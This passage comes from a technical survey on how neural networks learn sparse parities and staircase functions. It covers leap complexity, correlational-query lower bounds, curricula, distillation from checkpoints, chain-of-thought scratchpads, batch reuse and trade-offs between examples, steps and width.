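Abbe and colleagues prove part of the conjecture for Gaussian inputs and two-layer networks with smooth units. When the target is a single product of L ≥ 2 variables, SGD reaches any chosen error in n^(L−1) steps times a power of log n. They also prove that training plateaus under this procedure. If training of the hidden weights stops too early by a factor of a large enough power of log n, all those weights are still close to their starting values. In a network with at most about log n hidden units, no choice of output weights can then do noticeably better than always outputting zero.

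A second theorem covers sums of nested products, such as z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅, in which every term adds at least two variables. The largest leap again determines the total number of training steps. For the final stage, in which the output layer fits the target, the paper shows only that some suitable smooth unit exists.

The proofs modify ordinary training. The output weights start tiny and stay fixed while the hidden weights train, so the network's output is close to zero and each hidden unit develops independently. But the error then never shrinks, so the relevant weights would keep growing after they were large enough. The algorithm therefore caps the large weights and repeatedly rescales the small ones to a fixed total length. This step treats each input separately, so the analysis also requires the relevant directions to line up with individual inputs. The experiment with 300 hidden units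 used none of these changes.

The length of each plateau is harder to prove than the total training time. With one learning rate, chosen for the largest leap L, a smaller leap M takes about n^((M+L)/2 − 1) steps in the proof instead of n^(M−1). For n = 100 and leaps of 2 and then 4, this makes the first plateau in the proof about 10,000 steps long instead of 100. Changing the learning rate between stages gives the shorter times, but only if the leaps grow as training proceeds. Abbe and colleagues left open what happens when a large leap comes before a small one. In their experiments, a constant learning rate seemed to achieve the shorter times, and they suspect that training both layers together somehow limits the noise.

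Bruna and Hsu describe a later result in which the largest leap controls training for a much wider range of Gaussian targets, but it uses exact gradients and a procedure that refits the final function quickly while the hidden directions change slowly. For inputs made of bits, Kou and colleagues' theorem gives the conjectured number of examples, about n^(k−1), but only for single products and with sign SGD.

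### A matching lower bound for correlational learners

Abbe and colleagues also prove a lower bound for CSQ learners, which see only noisy correlations with the label. For example, suppose the target is z₁ + z₁z₂z₃z₄, n = 100, and the learner already knows z₁. The other three variables could be any of 156,849 sets, and the corresponding products are all uncorrelated with one another. By the same argument as for long parities, a query with a tolerance of 0.1 can eliminate at most 100 of those sets, so in the worst case the learner needs more than 1,500 queries.

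The same reasoning works for any leap L. After the learner has found everything it can reach through smaller leaps, each remaining monomial contains at least L unknown variables, and there are on the order of nᴸ possible choices for those variables. The number of queries divided by the square of the tolerance must therefore be at least a constant times nᴸ. For L ≥ 2, this matches the conjectured total for SGD of n^(L−1) steps with about n gradient entries each.

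The upper and lower bounds do not yet apply to the same inputs. The proof that SGD succeeds assumes Gaussian inputs, for which the CSQ lower bound is only n^(L/2). Abbe and colleagues expected that this bound could be raised to n^L, but Bruna and Hsu report a correlation-based method that needs only about n^(L/2) examples when the target depends on one direction. The weaker bound may therefore reflect a real difference between plain SGD and the best correlational learner.

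Online SGD is not a CSQ learner either, as Abbe and Sandon showed with their specially designed network. The conjecture excludes such networks by requiring starting weights that favour no direction. Abbe and colleagues suggest that this symmetry may restrict SGD about as much as noisy replies restrict a CSQ learner, but they don't prove this. Abbe and Boix-Adserà showed that when full gradient descent with added noise trains a fully connected network, the number of steps must be at least on the order of nᴸ times the variance of the noise.

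### When the obvious variables hide a leap

For Gaussian inputs, the leap can depend on the choice of axes. In its original variables, z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₂ has a leap of 1. Now let u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2, which are also independent Gaussian variables. The same function becomes

√2u + ½(u² − 1) − ½(v² − 1).

Here u appears on its own, but v appears only through its square, so the leap is 2. Rotating the axes cannot change how hard the problem is for a network whose starting weights are equally likely to point in any direction, so Abbe and colleagues argue that the largest leap over all rotations is the right measure. The network can quickly find the sum of z₁ and z₂, but it takes longer to distinguish them.

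*Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) finds the same structure when the target is a sum of two ReLU units. A single ReLU has an information exponent of 1, but the sum has a leap of 2. Gradient descent first learns the direction halfway between the two units, because its signal is detectable from a random start. It then learns the direction that separates them, which has a smaller, quadratic signal.

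Rotation is not available for binary inputs, but symmetry can have a similar effect, as in the merged staircase z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₁z₂z₃. SGD needs many more steps to break the symmetry between its three variables. Abbe and colleagues suggest avoiding this by giving each input its own random learning rate. The conjecture excludes such targets.

### Plateaus and costs that the leap does not measure

A target with a small leap can also produce a plateau. In *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs*, Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon (2026) studied two-layer networks on Gaussian inputs with unequal variances. They replaced the network with a small system of equations that tracks one number for each relevant input and one for each term of the target. For staircases of up to three terms, the equations predicted a loss curve with one step per term, and real networks roughly followed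 it. These targets all have a leap of 1 in their original variables, but the networks still had to learn the earlier terms before the later ones.

The same equations predict that, all else being equal, a product of two different variables takes √2 times as many steps to learn as the second Hermite polynomial of one variable, and experiments matched this. Both targets have a leap of 2, so the difference is a constant factor, which the conjecture leaves out. Turnbull and colleagues did not derive their equations rigorously, and the predictions are less accurate when hidden units specialise strongly. Their results don't test the conjecture directly, because they concern the effect of the inputs' variances rather than the power of n.

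The leap may also matter for training methods other than gradient descent. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) compares gradient descent with a new algorithm on two functions of 50 bits, one with a higher leap than the other. The new algorithm seemed to show the same difference between the functions that earlier work had attributed to the leap under gradient descent.

Like the merged-staircase theorem, the conjecture assumes a fixed number of relevant variables, so the training time needed to combine them counts only as a constant, which can be significant in practice. Abbe and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 1,000 hidden units on z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃, with 50 Gaussian inputs. The weights aligned with the three relevant inputs after a small number of steps, but the network then had trouble fitting the terms. A five-layer ResNet reached a better fit faster, although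 a two-layer network can easily represent the function.

With many relevant variables, fitting the target could become the main difficulty. Abbe and colleagues consider a target that contains z₁ + 2z₂ + 3z₃ + … and the product of a known subset of those variables. Its leap is 1 because the linear terms reveal every variable. The different coefficients also identify each variable, so a CSQ learner given the subset can write down the product without another query. A network trained by SGD still has to build that product from its hidden units, which may be hard if the subset is large.

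## Training on intermediate steps: curricula, teacher checkpoints and written reasoning

A single parity of k uniform bits has a leap of k, so the learner has no smaller part of it to learn first. Researchers have used the training data to supply the missing intermediate steps by changing which inputs the learner sees, replacing the labels with the outputs of a half-trained network, or adding intermediate results to each example. Each change can make the parity much easier to learn without altering the target or the length of its description. How hard a parity is to learn therefore depends on the training data as well as the function.

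### Unbalanced inputs

Suppose each bit is independently +1 with probability ¾ and −1 otherwise, so it averages 0.5, and the label is x₁x₂x₃. Multiplying the label by the relevant bit x₁ leaves x₂x₃, which averages 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Multiplying it by the irrelevant bit x₄ gives x₁x₂x₃x₄, which averages 0.0625. With balanced bits, both averages would be zero.

Part of each correlation arises only because the bits and the label lean towards +1. The label averages 0.125 and each bit averages 0.5, so this part is their product, 0.0625. Subtracting it leaves 0.1875 for a relevant bit and zero for an irrelevant one. A learner can therefore find S by measuring n correlations, one for each bit.

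Partly correct guesses also get credit again, because the correlation between two three-bit parities rises with the number of positions they share. It is 1/64 if they share none, 1/16 if they share one and 1/4 if they share two.

For bits that average μ, the correlation remaining after the subtraction is μ^(k−1) − μ^(k+1). With k = 20 and μ = 0.5, this is about 1.4 millionths, which would take hundreds of billions of examples to detect. With μ = 0.95, it is about 0.037, and a few thousand examples are enough. Longer parities therefore need more strongly biased inputs. Cornacchia and Mossel (2023) point out in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* that if each bit is +1 with probability 1 − 1/k, the computation needed to find S this way grows linearly with n and only polynomially with k.

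Single bits can also become informative without any bias. *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (Daniely and Malach, 2020) uses an odd k and draws half of the examples uniformly. In the other half, the k relevant bits are all +1 or all −1 with equal probability, while the irrelevant bits remain random. The product of an odd number of equal bits is that same bit, so each relevant bit matches the label throughout this half. Over the whole data set, each relevant bit has a correlation of ½ with the label for any odd k, while an irrelevant bit has a correlation of zero.

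Daniely and Malach prove that the first gradient step on a two-layer network picks out the relevant bits. Later steps combine the hidden units into the parity. A linear method fails on the same data unless its number of features or the size of its weights grows exponentially with k. The result for networks requires k to be at most about the tenth root of n, so k = 3 requires n to be at least about 59,000, ignoring constants.

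### Why a network needs balanced inputs as well

A learner can find S without computing the parity correctly on every input. With n = 100, k = 20 and bits that are +1 with probability 39/40, an input contains 2.5 bits of −1 on average, compared with 50 in a uniform input. Only about one biased input in 9,000 has five or more −1s among its 20 relevant bits, compared with 99.4 per cent of uniform inputs.

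A network trained only on biased inputs can therefore fit its training data by answering correctly when the number of relevant −1s is small. The training data barely constrain its answers for larger numbers. A program restricted to parities could extend the rule to those cases from S alone, but a general network has no such restriction. In Cornacchia and Mossel's experiments, fully connected networks reached zero training loss on strongly biased inputs but still made substantial errors on uniform ones.

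Their solution is a curriculum, an ordering of the training data from easier to harder examples. The network first trains on biased inputs, which reveal S, and then on uniform inputs, which show how to combine the bits. In their main experiment, a two-layer ReLU network with 100 hidden units learned a parity of 20 bits out of 100 in 16,000 epochs. Without a curriculum, the same kind of network was no better than chance after 25,000 epochs.

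The error on uniform inputs stayed at 50 per cent throughout the biased phase and fell quickly to zero after the switch, so the experimenters' schedule determined the length of the plateau. When they instead reduced the bias gradually, with the same target, this error declined slowly without a sudden drop.

Training time also depends on the starting bias. For a parity of 10 bits out of 100, training was fastest when the bits were strongly biased and took more than 100,000 steps when they were nearly balanced. It also took that long when the probability of +1 was 0.999. All ten relevant bits are then +1 in about 99 per cent of inputs, so the label rarely changes.

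Cornacchia and Mossel prove that a two-phase curriculum can learn a parity of k inputs, for any even k, in about n³k⁸ operations, ignoring logarithmic factors. For k = 4 and n = 100, this is far more than the 3.9 million possible sets of four inputs, so the theorem matters mainly when k grows with n. This proof uses an unusual loss function, and the bound rises to about n¹⁹ for a more standard one. Both proofs also rely on specially chosen starting weights and learning rates.

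A curriculum helps only if the easy examples follow the same rule as the hard ones. Cornacchia and Mossel construct targets that equal the parity on S when few of the input bits are +1 and the parity on a separate set T otherwise. Training on inputs with few +1s reveals S, but this doesn't help on uniform inputs, whose labels depend on T. They prove that, for any fixed number of training phases, noisy gradient descent on fully connected networks of polynomial size fails to learn some target of this kind, provided the size of T grows with n. They conjecture that changing the bias of the input bits gradually would work.

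Their curriculum also requires labels for inputs with any chosen bias, whereas most training starts from a fixed data set. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) therefore uses a mixture of sparse inputs, which are strongly biased, and dense inputs, and compares training on the sparse inputs first with training on the same mixture in random order. The paper proves that in some settings a two-layer ReLU network learns long parities if it trains on the sparse inputs first. In the same settings, any fully connected network trained by noisy gradient descent on randomly ordered examples needs additional steps to learn them, even if it is wider or deeper.

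### Learning from a half-trained network

Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher has usually finished training. If it has learned a parity, its outputs match the labels, so the student gets almost no new information from them. In progressive distillation, the student instead learns from a series of checkpoints, copies of the teacher saved during its training.

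Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum*, tested this on a parity of 6 bits out of 100, which can be chosen in about 1.2 billion ways. The teacher had 50,000 hidden units and the student had 100. A student that learned from checkpoints 100,000 steps apart learned about as fast as a much wider network. It learned faster than students trained on the labels or on the final teacher, which was saved after 20 million steps.

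In a further experiment, the teacher's accuracy rose from chance to nearly perfect between about 9.7 and 10.8 million steps. Panigrahi and colleagues trained students for a million steps on a single checkpoint from the beginning, middle or end of this rise, and then on the final teacher. Only the middle checkpoint, from 10.2 million steps, led to 100 per cent accuracy, even though it was less accurate than the one from the end. Students with 1,000 hidden units gave similar results.

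During the transition, the teacher's output correlated much more strongly with each of the six relevant bits than with any other bit. These correlations faded as training continued, because a perfect parity has no single-bit terms. While the correlations last, they act like the lower steps of a staircase. A target that contains each of the six bits as well as their product has a leap of 1, compared with 6 for the product alone.

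The student's information about S came from the teacher's mistakes. Panigrahi and colleagues made the teacher's outputs almost pure yes-or-no answers, so the student had no degrees of confidence to copy. Because the correct labels are uncorrelated with any single bit, any correlation between the teacher's answers and a relevant bit must come from inputs the teacher got wrong.

Panigrahi and colleagues also prove that a student needs fewer examples if it learns from one suitable intermediate checkpoint. It then needs on the order of 2ᵏn² examples to reach a fixed final error, ignoring logarithms, compared with about n^(k−1) when it learns from the labels. Learning from the final teacher also takes about n^(k−1) examples, unless the teacher's remaining errors are large enough to reveal S. For n = 100 and k = 6, these formulas give 640,000 and 10 billion examples. The proof assumes large batches,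 while the experiments used one example per step.

The same study also found the effect in BERT, a Transformer that fills in missing words, trained on text from Wikipedia and books. The teacher's loss fell rapidly early in training, and around the middle of this fall its predictions depended most on neighbouring words. A smaller student that learned from checkpoints starting at that point became more accurate than one trained only on the final teacher. Short-range word patterns seem to play a role similar to that of the single-bit terms, although nobody can list the correct features of English in advance as one can for a parity.

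### A parity written out in steps

Training can also include the intermediate results of the calculation. Let S = {2, 5, 6, 9}, and suppose that an input has x₂ = −1, x₅ = −1, x₆ = +1 and x₉ = −1. The parity can be computed as a running product:

| Result | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| y₁ | x₂ | −1 |
| y₂ | y₁ × x₅ | (−1) × (−1) = +1 |
| y₃ | y₂ × x₆ | (+1) × (+1) = +1 |
| y₄ (the label) | y₃ × x₉ | (+1) × (−1) = −1 |

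After the first step, every result is the product of two values that are already available. If the training data contains all four results, the learner can find each step separately. With n = 100, there are 100 candidates for y₁, 5,050 for y₂ (every pair among 101 known values), and 5,151 and 5,253 for the next two steps. The total is 15,554 candidates, compared with 3.9 million sets of four bits. For k = 50, the same method has fewer than 400,000 candidates, compared with about 10²⁹ sets of 50 bits.

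Language models can use data with written intermediate results directly because they produce output one symbol at a time, and each symbol becomes part of the input for the next. These written results are called a chain of thought or a scratchpad.

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* that training on intermediate steps helps a neural network learn parity. They arrange the steps as a tree, so in the example above the network first computes x₂x₅ and x₆x₉, then multiplies the results. Their simple recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates an internal state. When k = n/2 and the data includes the steps, the number of training updates it needs grows polynomially with n. Without the steps, full gradient descent needs exponentially many, by the argument of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues.

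Wies and colleagues use teacher forcing, which gives the network the correct earlier results during training, even if its own would have been wrong. After training, the network must rely on its own results, so one mistake can make all the later ones wrong. Wies and colleagues show that the final error rate is at most the sum of the error rates at the individual steps. A parity of 32 bits takes 31 multiplications, so if the network gets each one wrong in 0.1 per cent of cases, its final answer is wrong in at most 3.1 per cent.

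They also trained Transformers the size of the standard BERT model on inputs of 8 to 256 bits, half of them relevant. With 32 input bits, the network learned the task easily when trained on intermediate results, but without them it had learned nothing after more than two million steps. Even with intermediate results, accuracy rose abruptly, and a network was almost always right soon after it first did better than chance.

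The theorem extends to every function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time. A circuit of simple logic gates can compute any such function, and each gate's output can serve as an intermediate label. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions are impossible for any efficient algorithm to learn from inputs and final answers alone, yet a network can learn them from examples that include the gate outputs. Because those outputs supply the algorithm's intermediate results, the theorem does not show that the network could have discovered the algorithm without them.

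### Correct labels and correct inputs

Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, study a one-layer Transformer on the same tree of two-bit products. Multiplication is built into their network. The network averages two values, which gives 0 if they differ and ±1 if they agree, and then a fixed function turns 0 into −1 and ±1 into +1. Training only has to find which two positions to multiply at each step.

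With teacher forcing, one gradient update is enough to learn the parity if there are somewhat more than n² examples. At the start, the network gives equal attention to every available position. The gradient for a step with correct result c contains the average of c·a·b for every pair of earlier values a and b. This average is exactly 1 for the right pair, because c = ab, and close to zero for almost every other pair. A single large update therefore moves the attention for every step to the right two positions.

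Kim and Suzuki also remove teacher forcing, so that the network uses its own earlier results during training. The loss still compares every result with the correct one. Early in training the network's results are mostly wrong, and the errors multiply from one level of the tree to the next. To control this, the network also processes extra random inputs without labels. If its results at one level are all nearly −1 on these inputs, that level has not yet learned anything, and a filter sets the levels above it to zero. The levels then learn in order, one per update, so k = 32 takes five updates.

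Experiments with 64 input bits and ordinary small learning rates compared four versions. For k = 32, they gave these results:

- With only the final label, training reached a plateau almost immediately and never left it.
- With correct labels for every step but neither teacher forcing nor the filter, the loss on the steps fell substantially, but the final answer stayed at chance and training became unstable.
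- With teacher forcing, the network learned the parity.
- With the filter in place of teacher forcing, it also learned the parity, with a separate drop in loss for each level.

In the run with teacher forcing, the average loss over all steps fell steadily after an initial delay, while the loss on the final answer barely changed for a long time and then dropped suddenly near the end. Because the experimenters had labels for the intermediate steps, they could directly measure progress that the final-answer loss did not show.

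The steps also help more when their order is consistent. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) trained a Transformer on parities of up to 90 bits out of 100. The number of examples needed hardly depended on k when every example multiplied the relevant bits in the same order, but it grew almost linearly with k when each example used a random order. Even with random orders, learning was easier than with no steps.

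### The globality barrier

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, propose a measure called the globality degree, which applies to data with or without written steps. It is the smallest number of input symbols that, together with a count of how often each symbol occurs, give noticeable information about the label. Information is noticeable if it shrinks no faster than a power of n.

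A parity of k uniform bits has a globality degree of k when k is at most n/2, because any k − 1 bits are independent of the label and the overall count doesn't help. When the data contains the running products, each new result depends on two earlier values, so the degree is 2. Biased inputs also reduce the degree. In the three-bit example with an average of 0.5, one relevant bit carries information about the label, so the degree is at most 1. Unlike the leap, the globality degree doesn't require independent inputs.

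In their globality barrier conjecture, Abbe and colleagues propose that an ordinary Transformer can efficiently do better than chance exactly when the globality degree stays constant as n grows. This conjecture is coarser than the one about leaps, because it makes the same prediction for k = 3 and k = 10, as long as k stays fixed as n grows. It also covers only the first improvement over chance, not complete success.

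They prove that learning fails in one case, a variant of a task about cycles. In the basic task, the learner is given the connections between points and must decide whether two marked points lie on one large ring or on two rings of n points each. Any n − 1 of the connections give no information about the answer. A Transformer with 10 million weights failed to learn the task for n ≥ 7 within 100,000 training steps, but Transformers learned it easily when the data included a step-by-step walk around the ring.

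A network can learn such steps without learning a procedure that works at any length. Abbe and colleagues trained a Transformer on walks of 6 steps, but it failed on walks of 12. They then changed the format so that the network could use only the original question and its latest result to produce the next result. With this format, called an inductive scratchpad, it also succeeded on the longer walks. The same approach let a Transformer trained on parities of up to 30 bits handle inputs of 50 to 55 bits.

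*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) gives an upper bound on a network's error on new examples. For the parity of all n bits, this bound grows linearly with n when the network writes out the steps and exponentially when it doesn't. The bound applies to an idealised learner that fits the training data with small weights and a loss that changes little when the weights change slightly. It doesn't cover how long gradient descent would take to find such a solution, and a large upper bound doesn't prove that the actual error is large.

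### Removing the steps after training

Intermediate results might help by giving the network more room to calculate or by giving training a better signal. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) separates these explanations. Transformers trained with written steps computed parities of 8 to 256 bits perfectly, but their accuracy fell to about 50 per cent when the experimenters erased the steps. Other networks wrote no steps but were trained with the correct running result as a target at each position, and they solved the task in 15 of 18 runs. The training signal was therefore enough in most runs.

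Two theoretical papers study training that gradually removes the written steps. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves that a simplified one-layer Transformer can learn a hidden parity from written steps and still compute it after training has removed them from left to right. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves a similar result for k proportional to n, using log₂k layers and log₂k training stages. In both cases, the final network maps the input directly to the label, a task that gradient descent fails to learn when it trains on it from the start.

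### Who supplies the steps

These methods differ in how much someone must know about the target before training begins.

| Training signal | What supplies it | Does the supplier need to know S? |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in which the relevant bits are equal | The designer of the data | Yes |
| Biased inputs, then uniform ones | Someone who can obtain labels for chosen inputs | No |
| A mixed data set, with sparse inputs first | Someone who sorts the inputs by their share of −1s | No |
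| Teacher checkpoints | A network that learned from the labels | No, but the teacher must find S |
| Written intermediate parities | Someone who can carry out the calculation | Yes |

Using teacher checkpoints requires no human knowledge of S, but it doesn't remove the computation needed to learn the parity in the first place. The teacher in the six-bit experiment had 50,000 hidden units and trained for about ten million steps before its answers became useful. Of the three methods, training on written steps requires the most human knowledge. Whether human text supplies such steps for reasoning in general is a separate question.

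A network might instead invent its own steps. Abbe and colleagues call a scratchpad agnostic if the network can write on it freely and isn't trained on correct values for the intermediate steps. They conjecture that such a scratchpad does not overcome the globality barrier, and they prove this for their variant of the cycle task. The extra space doesn't help there because the final answer gives no signal about which first step would be useful.

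*Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) gives the network more guidance by training it in phases. In each phase, the network predicts the parity of a slightly longer string of bits, and it can use unlabeled internal results from earlier phases. If the latest internal result matches the parity of the first k bits, the network only has to multiply it by the next bit. In experiments, this worked much better than a curriculum without the internal results. The network forms these results itself, but the designer still chooses the sequence of shorter parities and supplies their labels.

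## Changing the learner: reused data, other uses of the label, and wider networks

The leap is computed from a target's monomials alone, but it measures difficulty only for certain kinds of learner. The leap conjecture covers only online SGD with squared loss, and the matching lower bound covers only CSQ learners, which measure correlations with the label. *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for Robustly Learning Real-valued Multi-index Models* (2025) notes that CSQ lower bounds are in general weaker than SQ lower bounds. A learner that can use other functions of the label, such as its square, may therefore avoid a large leap on some targets.

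### What the square of a label can reveal

Consider the target

h = z₁z₂ + z₁z₃ + z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃.

No variable appears on its own, so the first monomial adds at least two variables and the leap is 2. Now square the label. Each of the four monomials has a square of 1, and each pair of different monomials contributes twice its product. For example, z₁z₂ times z₁z₃ is z₂z₃, and z₁z₂ times z₁z₂z₃ is z₃. The result is

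h² = 4 + 2(z₁ + z₂ + z₃) + 2(z₁z₂ + z₁z₃ + z₂z₃),

which contains all three variables singly. The values of h show where this signal comes from:

| Relevant bits equal to −1 | h | h² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 | −2 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 |

The square h² is largest when all three bits are +1, so each of them correlates with it. With n = 100, a learner that correlates h with products of bits may have to try 4,950 pairs before it finds a correlation. A learner that uses h² has to compute only 100 correlations, one for each bit.

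The same trick cannot help with a single parity, because the square of its label is always 1. No other function of the label helps either, because any function of a label with only two possible values is a constant plus a multiple of the label itself. For the same reason, SQ and CSQ learners are equally powerful whenever there are only two possible labels.

A label with more than two values isn't always enough either. The target z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ can be 2, 0 or −2, but flipping the signs of z₂ and z₃ together never changes it. That flip also leaves every function of the label unchanged but reverses z₂ and z₃, so no function of the label correlates with either variable alone. Even a learner that knows z₁ and can transform the label in any way must still find z₂ and z₃ together.

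### A different leap for each loss

Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning Sparse Functions with Statistical and Gradient Queries*, turn this observation into a general definition. On uniform bits, they count a set of variables as detectable if some permitted function of the label has a nonzero Fourier coefficient on the product of those variables. The leap is the largest number of new variables the learner must add in any one step when it takes detectable sets in the best order. A CSQ learner may use only the label itself, which gives the ordinary leap, while an SQ learner may use any function of the label.

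The function h has a CSQ leap of 2 and an SQ leap of 1. For a parity of k bits, both leaps are k. Joshi and colleagues prove that the number of queries divided by the square of the tolerance must grow like n raised to the relevant leap, and that some learner achieves this rate. When labels can take many values, there is a target for any number k of relevant variables with an SQ leap of 1 and a CSQ leap of k − 1.

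They also consider learners that must choose all their queries in advance. For each variable, such a learner needs a detectable set that contains it. The exponent is the size of the smallest such set, for the variable where that size is largest. With correlational queries, the staircase z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ has an exponent of 3, because z₃ appears only in the last term. Its leap is 1 only for a learner that can use earlier answers to choose later queries.

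Changing the loss can give gradient descent access to transformed labels. Under squared loss, an example pushes the network's output in proportion to the label minus the output, which is linear in the label. Under absolute loss, |output − label|, the push is +1 if the output is too low and −1 if it is too high, so it depends only on the direction of the error.

Suppose a network outputs −1 on every input and the target is h. Absolute loss pushes the output up when the label is 4, 2 or 0, and down when it is −2. Over all inputs, this push has correlation −¼ with each relevant bit and zero with every other bit. The push from squared loss is h + 1, which has zero correlation with each individual bit. At other outputs, absolute loss splits the labels at different points. Combining these splits can isolate any one label value, so if some function of the label correlates with a variable, at least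 one split does too.

This is why, as Joshi and colleagues prove, gradients of the absolute loss are as powerful as SQ queries for finding the relevant variables, while gradients of the squared loss are only as powerful as CSQ queries. They connect this result to training in the mean-field setting of the merged-staircase theorem, where online SGD with order-n fresh examples learns targets whose leap for the chosen loss is 1 and gets stuck at a saddle on the others. Finding the relevant variables may still not be enough to fit h, because h is symmetric in its three variables, and this kind of symmetry stalled the simplified system on z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₁z₂z₃.

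### Why a second look at the same batch helps

Training with squared loss can also produce transformed labels if it uses the same examples more than once. Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* how two steps on one batch can be enough.

Take one hidden unit, and let the batch size be proportional to n. While the network's output is near zero, each example in the first step adds a multiple of its label times its input to the unit's weights. In the second step, the unit computes its weighted sum for an example x that it has already seen. The term that x itself added now contributes the label times x·x, and x·x is exactly n for a string of n bits. The overlap between x and any other example is only about √n, with a random sign. At a suitable learning rate, the new weighted sum is therefore

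old sum + c × label + noise,

where c depends on the learning rate and the unit, and the noise comes from all the other examples.

The slope of the unit's response now depends on the label. To a first approximation, it is a constant plus a multiple of y. The gradient for weight i multiplies this slope by y·xᵢ, so the second step includes the average of y²xᵢ. Higher-order terms add y³ and higher powers. For h, the average of y²xᵢ is 2 on the relevant bits, so the second step would move exactly the weights on those bits. This cannot happen in online SGD, because each example is new and has not yet contributed to the weights.

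Dandi and colleagues call the effect of the first step "hidden progress", but it differs from the hidden progress on sparse parities. The first step stores information about the labels of particular examples in the weights, which may still have no component in the relevant directions.

The theorem covers Gaussian inputs, smooth hidden units and fixed output weights. A direction is hard here if no polynomial function of the label correlates with the input's component in that direction. Two steps on the same batch align the hidden weights with every relevant direction that is not hard. If all relevant directions are hard in a slightly stronger sense, which also rules out correlation with some non-polynomial functions of the label, no fixed number of steps finds any of them as n grows. Once the weights have some alignment with the relevant directions, on the order of n more examples are enough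 to fit the function.

One experiment uses the third Hermite polynomial of a single hidden direction, y = s³ − 3s. The label has no linear signal, but its cube does, because the average of y³·s is 324. With 5,000 inputs and a batch of 15,000 examples, a single ReLU unit aligned with the hidden direction after two steps on the same batch. It learned nothing when each step used a new batch.

The theorem shows that a batch proportional to n is enough for a large class of targets with any leap. This disproves the conjecture by Abbe and colleagues that training with reused examples needs about n^(L/2) examples, or roughly 350,000 here, ignoring constants.

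Symmetric targets remain hard. The fourth Hermite polynomial has the same value at s and −s, so no function of the label can correlate with s, and neither method found the direction. When the target was the sum of two identical units, both methods learned only the direction halfway between them. The product z₁z₂z₃ of three Gaussian inputs is also hard because, as with z₂ and z₃ above, flipping the signs of two variables leaves the label unchanged.

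Other patterns of reuse can also work. *Repetita Iuvant* (2024) analyses SGD that processes each example twice in a row, and reports a similar effect in ordinary training over several epochs. Dandi and colleagues argue informally that the effect does not require Gaussian inputs and could arise even in a single pass over real data, because real data sets contain many near-duplicates.

Larger batches of fresh examples do not have the same benefit. *Online Learning and Information Exponents* (Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues, 2024) studies a single hidden direction with information exponent ℓ. For ℓ = 3 and n = 100, online SGD needs about 10,000 examples, which it can process in 10,000 steps of one example or 10 steps of 1,000. Still larger batches use more examples without reducing the number of steps. This limit comes from the term in the squared loss that penalizes large network outputs. Correlation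 loss lacks this term, so batches can grow to nearly n² examples and the number of steps can fall to a power of log n, while the total number of examples stays at about n².

### The grand staircase

More targets have a complete sequence of steps if the learner can transform the label as well as build on the variables it has found. Troiani, Dandi and colleagues (2024) call these targets grand staircase functions in *Fundamental computational limits of weak learnability in high-dimensional multi-index models*.

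They study Gaussian inputs and a number of examples proportional to n. They use approximate message passing, an algorithm that repeatedly multiplies its current estimates by the table of inputs. Its updates use the expected values of the relevant variables given the label, so it can respond to the label in whatever way is most informative. It is provably the best of the first-order iterative methods, a class that includes gradient descent, so if it cannot learn a function from order-n examples, no other method in the class can.

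Troiani and colleagues call a direction trivial if one iteration finds it from any number of examples proportional to n. A direction is easy if the algorithm can find it by amplifying an arbitrarily small initial hint once the ratio of examples to n exceeds a threshold. For a hard direction, that threshold is infinite, but the direction can still become learnable after the algorithm finds an easier one that interacts with it. The class of functions learnable in this way is considerably larger than the original staircase class.

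Parity is an extreme case because no transformation of the label reveals anything until the learner considers all the relevant variables together. If the label is instead a product of Gaussian variables, y = z₁z₂z₃, it has a leap of 3, but squaring it gives a second-order signal. Large factors are more likely when the product is large, so y² has a covariance of 2 with z₁² − 1. If the label is only the sign of z₁z₂z₃, which is a three-bit parity of the signs, it is independent of any two of the variables.

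*Learning sum of diverse features* (2024) describes an earlier algorithm that transforms the label to reduce the leap to at most 2, which is always possible when the label is a polynomial in one Gaussian direction. But the paper shows that when the target is a sum of many such polynomials, and their number grows as a power of n, the SQ lower bound on the number of examples can have an arbitrarily high exponent.

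In their survey, Bruna and Hsu compare these efficient methods with the limit set by information alone. In principle, a number of examples proportional to r × n is enough to find r relevant directions among n inputs, but the method that achieves this compares an enormous number of candidate subspaces and is generally infeasible. The best known efficient methods often need more examples. The leap thus exaggerates the difficulty of many real-valued targets, but transforming the label does not remove the gap between the number of examples that is enough in principle and the number that known efficient methods need.

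### Paying with examples, steps, width or luck

For a sparse parity, the learner has no better use of the label available, but it can still trade one resource for another. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, train networks on a fixed set of examples and express the SQ lower bound as a product. Ignoring logarithms, a network can succeed with probability δ only if

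weights × steps × examples > ½ × δ × number of possible sets.

For k = 6 and n = 100, there are about 1.2 billion possible sets. The product must exceed about 600 million for near-certain success, or 6 million for a 1% chance. The bound assumes worst-case errors in the gradient, and meeting it does not guarantee success. But it shows that a shortage of one resource need not prevent learning if another is plentiful.

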